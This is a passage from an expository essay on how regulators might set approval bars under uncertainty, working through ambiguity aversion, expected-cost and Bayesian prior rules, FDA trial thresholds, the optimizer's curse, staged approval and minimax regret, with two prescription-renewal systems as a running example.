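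### The smooth rule

The worst-case rule takes no account of how plausible the worst case is. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give every probability in the set a weight, and then average over all of them:

V(f) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)])

The weight μ(P) is how likely P is to be the right probability. The function φ represents the person's attitude to not knowing which P is right. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility, and A and B tie at +0.50. If φ flattens out as values rise, a possible bad average lowers the total more than an equally large good one raises it. A convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a larger a means greater aversion to ambiguity.

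Suppose B's true error rate is either 0.003% or 0.237%, with an average of 0.05%. The weights then have to be about 80% and 20%. We can convert the result into a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed value per case that the regulator would consider equally good:

−(1/a) × ln(0.80 × e^(−0.97a) + 0.20 × e^(1.37a))

This is about −0.09 when a is 1 and +0.23 when a is 0.5. The table includes A, with its true rate at one end of its range or the other and the same average.

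| Aversion to ambiguity (a) | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.49 | +0.23 |
| 1 | +0.48 | −0.09 |
| 2 | +0.46 | −0.59 |
| 10 | +0.35 | −1.21 |
| Unlimited (the worst-case rule) | +0.27 | −1.37 |

B fails once a exceeds about 0.86. A regulator cannot determine from test data what a should be, so people who agree completely about the evidence may still disagree about whether B passes. A passes at any value of a, so a longer record makes this disagreement matter less.

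The result also depends on the weights. Putting all of B's probability at the two ends of the range assigns a 20% chance to an error rate that is rather implausible given the data. If we instead spread the probability along an exponential curve with the same 0.05% average, so that low rates are the most likely, B is worth +0.31 at a = 1 and fails only when a reaches about 1.6.

The number of patients can also change the decision, because B's unknown error rate applies to all of them, so the uncertainty doesn't average out. Suppose the regulator applies the formula to the total value of all renewals, with a = 0.0001. Approving 5,000 renewals then has the same effect as a = 0.5 in the table, and is worth about +1,150. Approving 10,000 has the same effect as a = 1, and is worth about −900. So the regulator would approve B for 5,000 renewals but refuse it for 10,000.

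In an earlier draft of the paper, Klibanoff and colleagues argue that the worst-case rule mixes up belief and taste. If one regulator uses a wider set of probabilities than another, we can't tell whether it knows less or is more cautious. In the smooth rule, μ and the set of probabilities describe the information, and φ describes the attitude. This separation would suit a regulator, since statisticians could supply the weights and politicians could decide how cautious to be. Epstein (2010) disputes that the model achieves it, using thought experiments similar to Ellsberg's. In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply that their model handles the experiments without difficulty.

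In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) give the smooth rule a newer foundation for cases where the decision maker believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. Those cases include sampling uncertainty about B but not model uncertainty.

### Hill's rule for high stakes

Ellsberg's imaginary speaker would trust a shaky estimate for pennies but not for large sums. The economist Brian Hill builds on this idea with a rule that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence people should have in a probability judgement before using it.

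Under this rule, the decision maker has a series of nested sets of probabilities. Smaller sets represent more precise beliefs held with less confidence. The decision maker chooses a set based on the stakes, then applies the worst-case rule to it.

In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, Hill (2025) uses climate policy as an example. Climate scientists' best estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles, is 3°C. They have high confidence that it is likely between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. Under Hill's rule, a government could rely on the 5°C limit for a minor decision but might have to consider higher figures for a decision with enormous consequences.

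For A and B, statistical confidence bounds can stand in for Hill's sets, although his notion of confidence also covers doubts about relevance, which these bounds do not. The table shows each system's worst value at each level of confidence the stakes might require.

| Confidence needed | A's worst value | B's worst value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.48 | +0.16 |
| 90% | +0.32 | −0.95 |
| 95% | +0.27 | −1.37 |
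| 99% | +0.17 | −2.32 |

B passes only if the necessary confidence is below about 59%, while A passes for any level up to about 99.96%. A regulator might therefore accept either one for a few hundred renewals of a skin cream, but only A for a whole state's heart medicines.

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends the approach as a guide to rational policy under severe uncertainty and argues that it compares well with other prominent alternatives to the Bayesian account. Its main practical advantage here is that the regulator can match the level of caution to the stakes of each decision. But someone still has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. A regulator who always required 99% confidence would reject almost anything new, and B's verdict changes at confidence levels well below those statisticians normally use.

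### How common ambiguity aversion is

Later experiments have generally confirmed that most people avoid the ambiguous urn when they have a moderate or high chance of winning. When winning is unlikely, or when people stand to lose rather than gain, many prefer the ambiguous option. Attitudes differ a lot from person to person but seem fairly stable over time, and researchers have found little evidence that attitudes measured with urns predict what people do outside the laboratory. A regulator trying to prevent harm is dealing with losses, so it can't assume that the public shares the caution people show when betting for prizes.

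Ambiguity aversion may partly reflect trouble with combining probabilities. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, compared people's attitudes to ambiguous urns with their attitudes to compound lotteries, in which one random draw sets the odds for another. For example, a first draw might set the number of red balls in an urn of ten, with every number from 0 to 10 equally likely. The overall chance of drawing red is then exactly 50%, so someone who prefers a plain 50% chance is not avoiding an unknown probability. Halevy found that the two attitudes were tightly associated. People who treated compound lotteries as equivalent to simple ones were also neutral about ambiguity, while those who avoided or sought ambiguity generally did not treat the lotteries as equivalent.

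A follow-up, *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, found a much weaker link. Most people who were neutral about ambiguity failed to combine the probabilities correctly. Almost a quarter of those who did combine them correctly still cared about ambiguity, and all of these were among the more quantitatively sophisticated participants. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) tested policy makers as well as students. Most of them combined objective probabilities correctly when the problems were simple enough, and their attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely related to how they treated subjective probabilities. Poor arithmetic therefore probably explains some but not all ambiguity aversion.

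None of this shows that ambiguity aversion is rational, because many people can share a mistake. Ellsberg's evidence that people stick to their choices after reflection is more relevant, but it came from a small circle of experts who disagreed with one another. Klibanoff and colleagues call the case for departing from Savage's principle debatable, but they maintain that many people would find the departure justified on reflection.

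Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, explain ambiguity aversion as a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, people are sensibly suspicious of bets with unknown odds, because whoever offers the bet may have rigged it. They then carry that suspicion into experiments where nobody has rigged anything. If this is right, ambiguity aversion is a mistake in Ellsberg's game but might be sensible in regulation, where a developer who chooses which cases to test and which results to submit has some control over the odds. The regulator could then justify its suspicion with ordinary probabilities, by estimating how much the developer is likely to have overstated its results.

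### Free information and changes of plan

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that ambiguity aversion leads people to let irrelevant past costs affect their choices and to turn down free information, which most economists would regard as irrational. The three-colour urn shows how information can become unwelcome. Suppose a player who prefers bet IV to bet III can find out, before choosing, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, III wins on red and IV wins on black. The chance of red is now between one-third and one, and the chance of black is between zero and two-thirds, so the worst-case rule favours III.

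The player therefore prefers IV at first but knows that the news will either make no difference or lead them to switch to III. Before hearing the news, the player values IV at $67 and III at $33. A player who expects to switch would pay up to $33 not to hear it.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such behaviour reflects a trade-off that arises naturally under ambiguity. Information is still valuable in itself, but people who expect to change their minds also value being able to commit to a choice. A player who could commit to IV would lose nothing by hearing whether the ball was yellow.

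The problem is more serious for a regulator who follows the worst-case rule. Suppose someone offers to test B on another 3,000 cases for free, and the regulator would approve B only if it made no errors. If B's true rate were 0.133%, it would pass about 1.8% of the time and then lose 0.33 per case, so the offer would have an expected value of −0.006. If the true rate were 0.003%, B would pass 91% of the time and the expected value would be +0.89. Under the worst-case rule, the regulator considers only the −0.006, which is lower than the 0 from refusing B, and turns down the test. But if someone ran the test anyway and B made no errors, B would have 1 error in 5,000 cases in total, and the same regulator would approve it because its upper confidence bound would be 0.095%.

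Committing in advance helps less here than it does with the urn. A regulator that could commit would have no reason to avoid the test, but it would ignore the result, because any plan that might approve a bad system has a negative worst case. Part of the trouble is that the rule includes no method for learning from evidence. Each member of the set is a fixed error rate, and no test result changes a fixed rate. The range narrows only if the regulator has a separate method for discarding rates that fit the data badly. Al-Najjar and Weinstein likewise complain that the theories lack a useful account of how people should update their beliefs.

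Some versions of ambiguity aversion avoid these difficulties. Theorists have found sets of probabilities for which the worst-case rule stays consistent over time, but only if the order and type of information are fixed in advance. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* argues that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticisms do not apply to newer models. The smooth rule does better in the free-test example. With 80% and 20% weights and a = 1, the regulator values approving B immediately at −0.09 per case and so refuses, but it values testing B first and approving it if it makes no errors at +0.63. A regulator can therefore be averse to ambiguity and still want more evidence, as long as it doesn't judge options by their worst case alone.

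### Choosing the set

The verdicts also depend on which probabilities the regulator includes. A's worst value is +0.27 if its test cases represent real patients. If the regulator also allows for the untested patients from the earlier example, the 5% of real users whose health has changed and for whom the error rate is 2%, A's worst possible error rate rises to about 0.17% and its worst value falls to −0.70, so the rule rejects it too. A's test record can't show whether the regulator should include this possibility, but a regulator that includes every danger anyone can describe will approve nothing.

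Choosing a single prior doesn't remove the problem. An analyst who starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely will estimate B's rate at 0.1% after the test, twice the measured rate and exactly on the bar. Both methods require judgement, but a set shows which assumptions matter. If a system passes under every reasonable assumption, nobody needs to settle which one is correct. If it passes under only some, as A now does, the regulator at least knows to check whether the test included patients whose health had changed.

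### When refusal is ambiguous too

All the calculations so far count refusal as exactly 0, as though the regulator knew what would happen to patients without the service. Ellsberg noticed that his rule tends to favour existing practice, because the risks of a familiar activity seem well understood. He added that this confidence may be self-deceptive if people are overlooking some of the dangers.

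Utah can't tell from the national estimate of deaths linked to missed medication, for instance, how many of its own patients would go without medicine if it refused a particular service. A patient who renews the medicine some other way and comes to no harm counts as 0. Suppose that without B, between 0 and 0.2% of patients would miss their medicine and suffer harm also valued at −1,000. Refusal is then worth between −2 and 0 per case. Its worst value, −2, is lower than B's −1.37, so the worst-case rule now approves B. The rule switches to approval once the highest plausible share of patients harmed by refusal exceeds about 0.14%.

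Aversion to ambiguity therefore supports a stricter standard for B only if the regulator knows more about what happens without B than about what happens with it. This may be true where patients can easily see a doctor. Where many people have no regular doctor and nobody tracks whether they take their medicine, the regulator may know less about the effects of refusing B than about B's error rate, and aversion to ambiguity can then favour approving B.

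## The case for a bar set by expected costs

If refusing a system can also harm patients, a regulator could estimate the average outcome of approval and of refusal, and choose the better one. This applies Savage's standard theory to safety. The regulator would approve a system when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and would give the same verdict to two systems with the same expected error rate, even if it knew much more about one of them.

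With the values from the worst-case calculation, a system breaks even at an error rate of about 0.1%. A and B both have an expected rate of 0.05%, so each is worth +0.50 per case and passes. B could turn out much worse or much better than expected. Suppose 100 systems like B apply, 80 with a true error rate of 0.003% and 20 with a rate of 0.237%, and the regulator can't tell which are which. Approving them all yields an average of about +0.50 per case, while rejecting them all yields nothing, even though it keeps out the 20 bad systems.

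This argument assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of errors. If error rates above 0.2% also overloaded emergency departments, doubling the harm per error from 1,000 to 2,000, B's average value would fall to about +0.02. A's value would stay at +0.50, because its plausible error rates are all well below 0.2%. Even a regulator who cares only about averages would then have a reason to prefer A, the system with the narrower range.

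### Claxton's argument against significance tests

The health economist Karl Claxton made the best-known argument for basing medical decisions on averages. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) argued that a health service should adopt whichever treatment has the higher expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Patients have to receive one treatment or the other, so keeping the old one until the evidence reaches significance means giving them the treatment that currently looks worse.

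Suppose a trial finds that a new treatment gives patients an extra 0.1 years of healthy life at the same cost, with a standard error of 0.08 years. The result isn't significant at the usual 2.5% level. But if the health service had no earlier reason to favour either treatment, there is about an 89% chance that the new one is better. If the service keeps 10,000 patients on the old treatment, they lose an expected 1,000 years of healthy life.

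For Claxton, uncertainty matters to a separate decision about whether to pay for more research. Systems A and B both pass, but only B is worth testing further. Nothing the regulator could plausibly learn about A's error rate would change the decision to approve it, so more testing has no value for that decision. With B, there is about a 20% chance that the true rate is 0.237%, and a regulator who found this out would avoid a loss of 1.37 per case. Perfect information about B is therefore worth about 0.28 per case, or 2,800 over 10,000 renewals, which is nearly the cost of three harmful errors.

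### How a prior can tighten the bar

So far, we have assumed that the expected error rate equals the measured one. That is reasonable only if the regulator knew nothing useful before the test. If most similar systems in the past had error rates above 0.05%, a short run of good results shouldn't completely outweigh that experience.

A regulator can express the earlier experience as a number of imaginary test cases. Let p₀ be the error rate it expected before the test, and n₀ the number of cases that this expectation is worth. If the system then makes errors at a measured rate p̂ in n real cases, the new expected rate is the weighted average

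(n₀p₀ + np̂) / (n₀ + n).

The regulator approves the system if this is no higher than the break-even rate c. Rearranged, the condition is

p̂ ≤ c − (n₀/n)(p₀ − c).

Statisticians usually write a prior of this kind as a beta distribution. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) calls the distribution's two parameters "pseudo-counts" and their sum the prior's effective sample size.

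Suppose c = 0.1%, p₀ = 0.2% and n₀ = 1,000. These values of p₀ and n₀ are equivalent to having already seen 2 errors in 1,000 cases. A's measured error rate may then be as high as 0.0975%, but B's may be no higher than 0.05%. Multiplying the condition by n shows that each system must make at least n₀(p₀ − c) fewer errors than its break-even number, and here n₀(p₀ − c) is 1. A would break even with 40 errors, so it may make up to 39, while B would break even with 2, so it may make only 1. B made 1 error, which puts it exactly on the bar, and A made 19 fewer than its limit.

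If p₀ is below c, thin evidence loosens the requirement instead. With p₀ = 0.05% and the same weight, B could pass with an observed rate of up to 0.125%, and a system with only 500 cases could pass with up to 0.2%. The regulator would approve even an untested system, because it already expected the system to be safe enough. The table compares the two priors with the confidence-bound rule.

| Test cases | Most errors allowed, sceptical prior (p₀ = 0.2%) | Most errors allowed, favourable prior (p₀ = 0.05%) | Most errors allowed, confidence-bound rule |
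|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | no passing score |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2 | no passing score |
| 3,000 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| 40,000 | 39 | 40 | 29 |

Even with the sceptical prior, this rule is much more lenient than the confidence bound. On 2,000 cases, a good system with a true error rate of 0.05% passes about 74% of the time, but a system with twice the permitted error rate also passes about 9% of the time. Someone who sets the bar by expected costs accepts this if the benefit from the good systems approved exceeds the harm from the bad ones.

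A prior that looks neutral can be just as demanding as a sceptical one. Treating every error rate as equally likely amounts to setting p₀ at 50% and n₀ at 2, which has almost exactly the same effect as adding one error to a system's record, as the sceptical prior does.

The formula also assumes that the test cases represent real use. If A's 40,000 cases came from simulated patients and the regulator counted each as a twentieth of a real case, A would have an effective record of 2,000 cases and face the same requirement as B. If the regulator has a specific doubt, such as whether A's test left out patients whose health had changed, they can instead assign it a probability. Suppose including those patients would raise A's error rate from 0.05% to about 0.15%. Under the expected-cost rule, the regulator would approve A unless they thought it more likely than not that the test left those patients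 out. Unlike the worst-case rule, this rule lets the regulator approve something without ruling out every danger, but the decision depends on a probability that they can't get from the test data.

### The optimizer's curse

The sceptical prior also corrects for selection. Suppose 100 developers each submit a system with a true error rate of 0.15%, which is over the bar. After 2,000 test cases each, about 20 of them will have made no more than one error, and their average measured rate will be about 0.04%. A regulator who approves every system with a record as good as B's and takes the scores at face value will approve about 20 unsafe systems and believe they are about four times as safe as they are. If each system had faced 40,000 cases instead, it is very unlikely that any would have matched A's record.

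Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly by luck, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed. One of their examples, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer’s curse*, has three options whose true values are all zero. If the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. The expected disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of their figures for this effect but left the pattern unchanged.

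The statistician Andrew Gelman, who reached similar results independently with two colleagues, stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the choice may still be the best one available, even though the person choosing expects too much from it. When the options have had different amounts of testing, however, the one with the best measured result may not be the best choice. If B had made no errors in 2,000 cases, its measured rate of 0% would look better than A's 0.05%. With the sceptical prior, B's expected rate would be 0.067% and A's 0.054%, so A would still be the safer choice.

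Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates with a prior, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Their approach gives even a regulator with no aversion to ambiguity a reason to demand a better score from B, because thinly tested systems with excellent scores are more likely to have been lucky. The adjustment removes the bias only if the prior roughly matches the systems that apply. If most applicants are better than the regulator assumes, the regulator will be too strict with newcomers.

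### Significance thresholds for drugs

The most detailed applications of this approach concern drug trials. Researchers compare patients who take a new drug with patients who take a placebo or an existing treatment, and calculate the chance that a useless drug would do at least as well by luck. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants that chance to be no more than 2.5%, whatever the disease.

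Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which approval threshold would do patients the least expected harm. They assumed that a drug either works, improving the measured response by one-eighth of a standard deviation, or does nothing except cause side effects, and gave each possibility a 50% chance. They chose the threshold and trial size together, because a larger trial makes mistakes less likely but exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and delays a good one for everyone else.

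They took the costs of the two errors from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States. The cost of rejecting a good drug was the severity of the disease, which they measured as

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease).

Years lived with disability count for more when the condition is worse. For example, a year with mild anaemia counts as 0.005 and one with terminal cancer and no medication as 0.519. The formula gave 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Applied to the adverse effects of medical treatment, it gave 0.07, which served as the cost of approving a useless drug for any disease.

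| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% | 2,447 |

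The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), puts the best threshold at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. On this analysis, the 2.5% rule is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for milder ones.

Their solution has the same structure as the formula for A and B. With a 50% prior, and with r as the cost of rejecting a good drug divided by the cost of approving a useless one, the smallest measured benefit that justifies approval is

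½ − 128 × ln(r)/n

as a share of the benefit the researchers hope for, where n is the number of patients in each group. If the two errors cost the same, the drug has to show half the hoped-for benefit, however large the trial. For pancreatic cancer r is about 10, and with 1,027 patients in each group the drug has to show only about 21%, compared with 69% under the 2.5% rule. Thin evidence loosens the requirement if rejecting a good drug is the more costly error, and tightens it if approving a useless one is. For prostate cancer, r is about 0.7, and the share rises from 52% in the best trial to 59% with 500 patients in each group.

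The best threshold for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the inputs. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that it rises from 27.9% to 51.2% if the chance that a drug works is 60% instead of 50%. At 51.2%, the regulator would approve a drug that did very slightly worse than the placebo in its trial. The threshold rises partly because the best trial also shrinks, to roughly 700 patients in each group by their formulas.

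The formulas may also overstate the harm of rejecting a good drug. They use the full severity of the disease, which assumes that an effective drug would remove the whole burden, and few cancer drugs do. If a drug removed only a tenth of it, the same formulas would put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at about 3.6%, close to the customary 2.5%. This objection doesn't undermine the claim that thresholds should vary with the disease, but whether 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer depends on how much a successful drug would help.

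A later study, *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023), asked people with heart failure to choose between hypothetical devices. The devices differed in how much they raised the risk of death or complications and in how many extra years they gave with the same or better physical function. From the answers, the researchers estimated how much patients would lose from a wrong approval and from a wrong rejection. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best threshold was 3.2%. For riskier devices or more cautious patients, it could be below 2.5%. Device makers and the FDA paid for the work, but the results give little support for a radically lower bar for these devices.

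Regulators may also be strict partly to avoid blame. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that this is one reason the FDA gives too much weight to harm from drugs it approves compared with harm from keeping drugs off the market. An explicit calculation would at least make that weighting visible.

### The FDA's changes in 2026

In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on using Bayesian methods for the main analysis of drug trials. In its summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the agency asks companies to specify and justify the prior in advance and to explain how it affects the results. Xtalks' *FDA Draft Guidance Sets Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* gives an example: a company could define success as a 97.5% probability that the drug's benefit exceeds a meaningful minimum.

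A criterion of this kind uses a prior, but it doesn't set the bar by expected costs. With the favourable prior from the table, B's expected error rate after its test is 0.05%, half the break-even rate of 0.1%, so the expected-cost rule approves it. But the probability that B's true rate is below 0.1% is only about 89%, so a regulator who required 97.5% would reject B and approve A. Requiring a high probability that the true rate is below break-even is another way to hold weaker evidence to a stricter bar.

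The FDA's draft guidance lets trial designers consider the consequences of "approving an ineffective drug or of not approving an effective drug" when they set success criteria, according to a passage quoted in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (Więcek 2026). The passage is a single paragraph, and Więcek finds it hard to imagine anyone confidently designing a trial from it. In *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, Viele (2026) reports that most Bayesian trials at the FDA so far have still kept the chance of approving an ineffective drug at 2.5%. Viele, whose firm designs such trials, cites one precedent for weighing outcomes against each other, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide that combined efficacy, safety and weight loss in one score.

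The FDA also changed how many trials it expects. It had usually wanted two successful pivotal trials, the large trials on which approval mainly rests. In February 2026, FDA leaders Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad announced that the new default would be one pivotal trial supported by confirmatory evidence. The law has allowed this since 1997, according to *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had already become the most common number of studies behind an approval from 2017. In June the FDA issued revised draft guidance that widens the circumstances in which a single trial is enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

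A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the 2.5% level and a 1 in 1,600 chance, or about 0.06%, of passing two. The lowest threshold Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for any of 25 diseases was 1.1%, so by their figures the two-trial standard was too strict for all of them. For diabetes, two trials are about 21 times as strict as their best threshold, and one trial is about half as strict. The new default of one trial is closer to the best threshold, but it still doesn't depend on how severe the disease is. According to AJMC, a managed-care news outlet, the change will mostly affect drugs for common diseases, because the FDA already often approved cancer and rare-disease drugs on one trial.

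These calculations treat a second trial only as protection against a chance result. A second trial with different doctors, hospitals and patients can also reveal flaws in the first that enlarging it would not. Whether confirmatory evidence can replace that check depends on how independent it is of the main trial.

### Who chooses the prior

The choice of prior matters most when there is least evidence. Lowering p₀ from 0.2% to 0.05% raises the highest measured error rate allowed for B by 150%, from 0.05% to 0.125%, but raises A's limit by only 4%. A developer with a short record therefore has the most to gain from a favourable prior.

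In the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Scott Evans and three other trial statisticians objected that Bayesian methods could make results less objective because the sponsor or investigator may choose the prior. They also warned about strong assumptions that sometimes can't be checked. Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, agrees that a bad prior can produce a bad result, but replies that a prior is based on evidence too and that anyone can inspect it if the company states it openly. He also agrees with them that companies should show the result both with and without the informative prior.

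One of Gelman's readers argued that the real problem is a conflict of interest and the regulator should tell the company which prior to use. Gelman would let companies propose the prior if they justify it, since they already choose the statistical model and the effect size used to plan the trial. He agrees that letting them choose it without scrutiny would be a conflict of interest.

Letting the regulator choose the prior also creates problems. Viele asks how the FDA would ensure that two companies face similar priors when its experts disagree, and how a company could be sure that a new reviewer wouldn't change a prior the agency had already accepted. A regulator could reduce both problems by basing the prior on the records of all comparable products and publishing it before anyone applies. But a new kind of AI system may have few comparable products, and people could reasonably disagree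 about which ones count.

The regulator can also check how much the choice of prior matters. With a prior given the weight of 1,000 cases, B passes if the expected error rate before the test was no higher than 0.2%, and A passes if it was no higher than 2.1%. Hardly anyone who thought the systems worth testing would have expected a rate as high as 2.1%, so people with very different priors can agree to approve A, though they may well disagree about B. If the regulator resolves that disagreement by requiring B to pass under every reasonable prior, it is again judging B by its worst expected value.

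### When one group bears the harm

Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that a calculation like theirs may weigh small benefits for many patients against devastating consequences for a few. Suppose 5% of the patients who use a renewal service have had a recent change in health, and the service's error rate is 1% for them and 0.02% for everyone else. The overall rate is about 0.07%, so the service passes. The average case is worth +0.31, but a case is worth −9.01 for patients whose health has changed and +0.80 for the rest. In 10,000 renewals, the 500 patients whose health had changed would suffer about five harmful errors, and the other 9,500 about two.

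If the service can identify these patients, sending them to a doctor already follows from the expected-cost rule. Leaving them out raises the total value of the 10,000 renewals from about 3,100 to about 7,600, as long as seeing a doctor instead does them no harm. The conflict between what is best on average and what is best for this group is hardest to avoid when nobody can tell in advance who belongs to the group, or when excluding its members would leave them without treatment.

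Consent can make a bar based on averages more acceptable. A cautious patient can refuse a heart device that the FDA approved because most patients would accept the risk. But patients who renew a prescription online may not know that a change in their kidneys has put them at greater risk, so they can't make the same choice.

A regulator could keep the method but count harm to people who are already badly off as a higher cost. It could also require the service to meet the bar separately for each group, so that gains for some patients could not offset losses to others. That protects small groups only if the tests include enough of their members. About 100 of B's 2,000 test cases would come from patients whose health had changed, and even if B made no errors in those cases, the upper confidence bound on that group's error rate would be 3%.

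## The case for limited approval while evidence is gathered

B's developer could run more tests, but the regulator may not learn how B performs on patients whose health has changed until some of them use it. Advocates of staged approval would therefore approve B for a limited number of patients. They would keep the bar at 0.1% and allow wider use only once there is evidence on whether B meets it. B would not need a better score than A, but it would have to wait longer for full access.

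If B's true error rate is 0.237%, the top of its plausible range, 100,000 renewals would produce about 237 harmful errors. A limit of 3,000 renewals would reduce that to about 7, or fewer if physicians checked the renewals first. But if B is as good as its record suggests, the limit keeps a useful service from most patients while evidence is gathered.

### Why a better score cannot always replace evidence

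With only 2,000 cases, B would fail the confidence-bound rule even if it had a perfect score. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how severe this problem becomes for software that must almost never fail. They recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a requirement for some safety-critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours prompted the work.

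Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, and that every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. The failure-free run makes high rates less plausible, so a rate of λ failures per hour now has a weight of te^−λt. To find the chance that the program survives another T hours, we average e^−λT over all possible rates:

∫ te^−λt × e^−λT dλ = t / (t + T)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. A rate of one failure in a billion hours means a risk of 1 in 100 million on a ten-hour flight. To justify that figure, the program would already need to have run for about a billion hours without failing. By the same formula, if B had made no errors in 2,000 cases, it would have a 50% chance of making none in the next 2,000 and a 17% chance of making none in the next 10,000.

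Engineers may have good reasons to start with more confidence, such as careful development methods or a good record with similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this kind of evidence could support such extreme claims. They thought that engineers more often lack a way to show that a system meets the strictest requirements than a way to build one that does. NASA sometimes accepts a larger safety factor in place of a strength test, but even then it wants a separate reason to trust the analysis.

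Limited use can supply the missing record for a bar of 1 in 1,000, because 3,000 error-free renewals are enough. It can't for the aviation figure, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to reach the three billion failure-free hours required under the rule of three.

### Minimax regret

One way to decide how many patients should use B in the meantime is minimax regret. The Northwestern University economist Charles Manski applies this rule to public policy in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025). Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice the decision maker could have made knowing the facts. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

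Suppose the new option is worth between L and U per case and the existing one is worth s, somewhere between the two. The regulator gives the new option to a share δ of patients. If it turns out to be worth U, everyone should have had it, and the regret is (1 − δ)(U − s). If it turns out to be worth L, nobody should have had it, and the regret is δ(s − L). Raising δ reduces the first figure and increases the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

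(1 − δ)(U − s) = δ(s − L), which gives δ = (U − s) / (U − L).

B is worth between −1.37 and +0.97 per case, and refusing it is worth 0. The share of cases approved for B is therefore 0.97/2.34, or about 41%, which limits the regulator's regret to at most 0.57 per case. Regret could reach 0.97 if the regulator refused B and 1.37 if it approved B for everyone. A is worth at least +0.27 per case whatever its true error rate, so withholding it from anyone would be a mistake, and its share is 100%.

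The share changes as evidence comes in. The table uses the same values and confidence bounds for other test records.

| Errors and cases | Lowest value | Highest value | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | −28.99 | +1.00 | 3% |
| 0 in 1,000 | −2.00 | +1.00 | 33% |
| 1 in 2,000 (B) | −1.37 | +0.97 | 41% |
| 1 in 5,000 | +0.05 | +0.99 | 100% |
| 2 in 5,000 | −0.26 | +0.93 | 78% |
| 5 in 5,000 | −1.10 | +0.61 | 35% |
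| 10 in 5,000 | −2.40 | −0.09 | 0% |

For a system with no errors in n cases, the share is about n/3,000. It grows with every success and reaches 100% at 3,000 cases, where the confidence-bound rule would switch straight from refusal to approval.

A regulator using minimax regret would accept the free test that a regulator following the worst-case rule would turn down. Refusing both B and the test has a possible regret of 0.97 per case, while testing B on another 3,000 cases and approving it only if it makes no errors has a possible regret of about 0.42. If the value of refusal is also uncertain, anywhere from −2 to 0 because some patients would miss their medicine, B's share rises to about 68%.

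The 41% depends on treating B's confidence bounds as hard limits. Statisticians often apply minimax regret differently, choosing a policy before they see the data and judging it by its average regret over all the results the test might give. According to *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023), the best policies under this approach often give every patient the same option when enough data would reveal which is better, but splitting patients can be best when even unlimited data would not.

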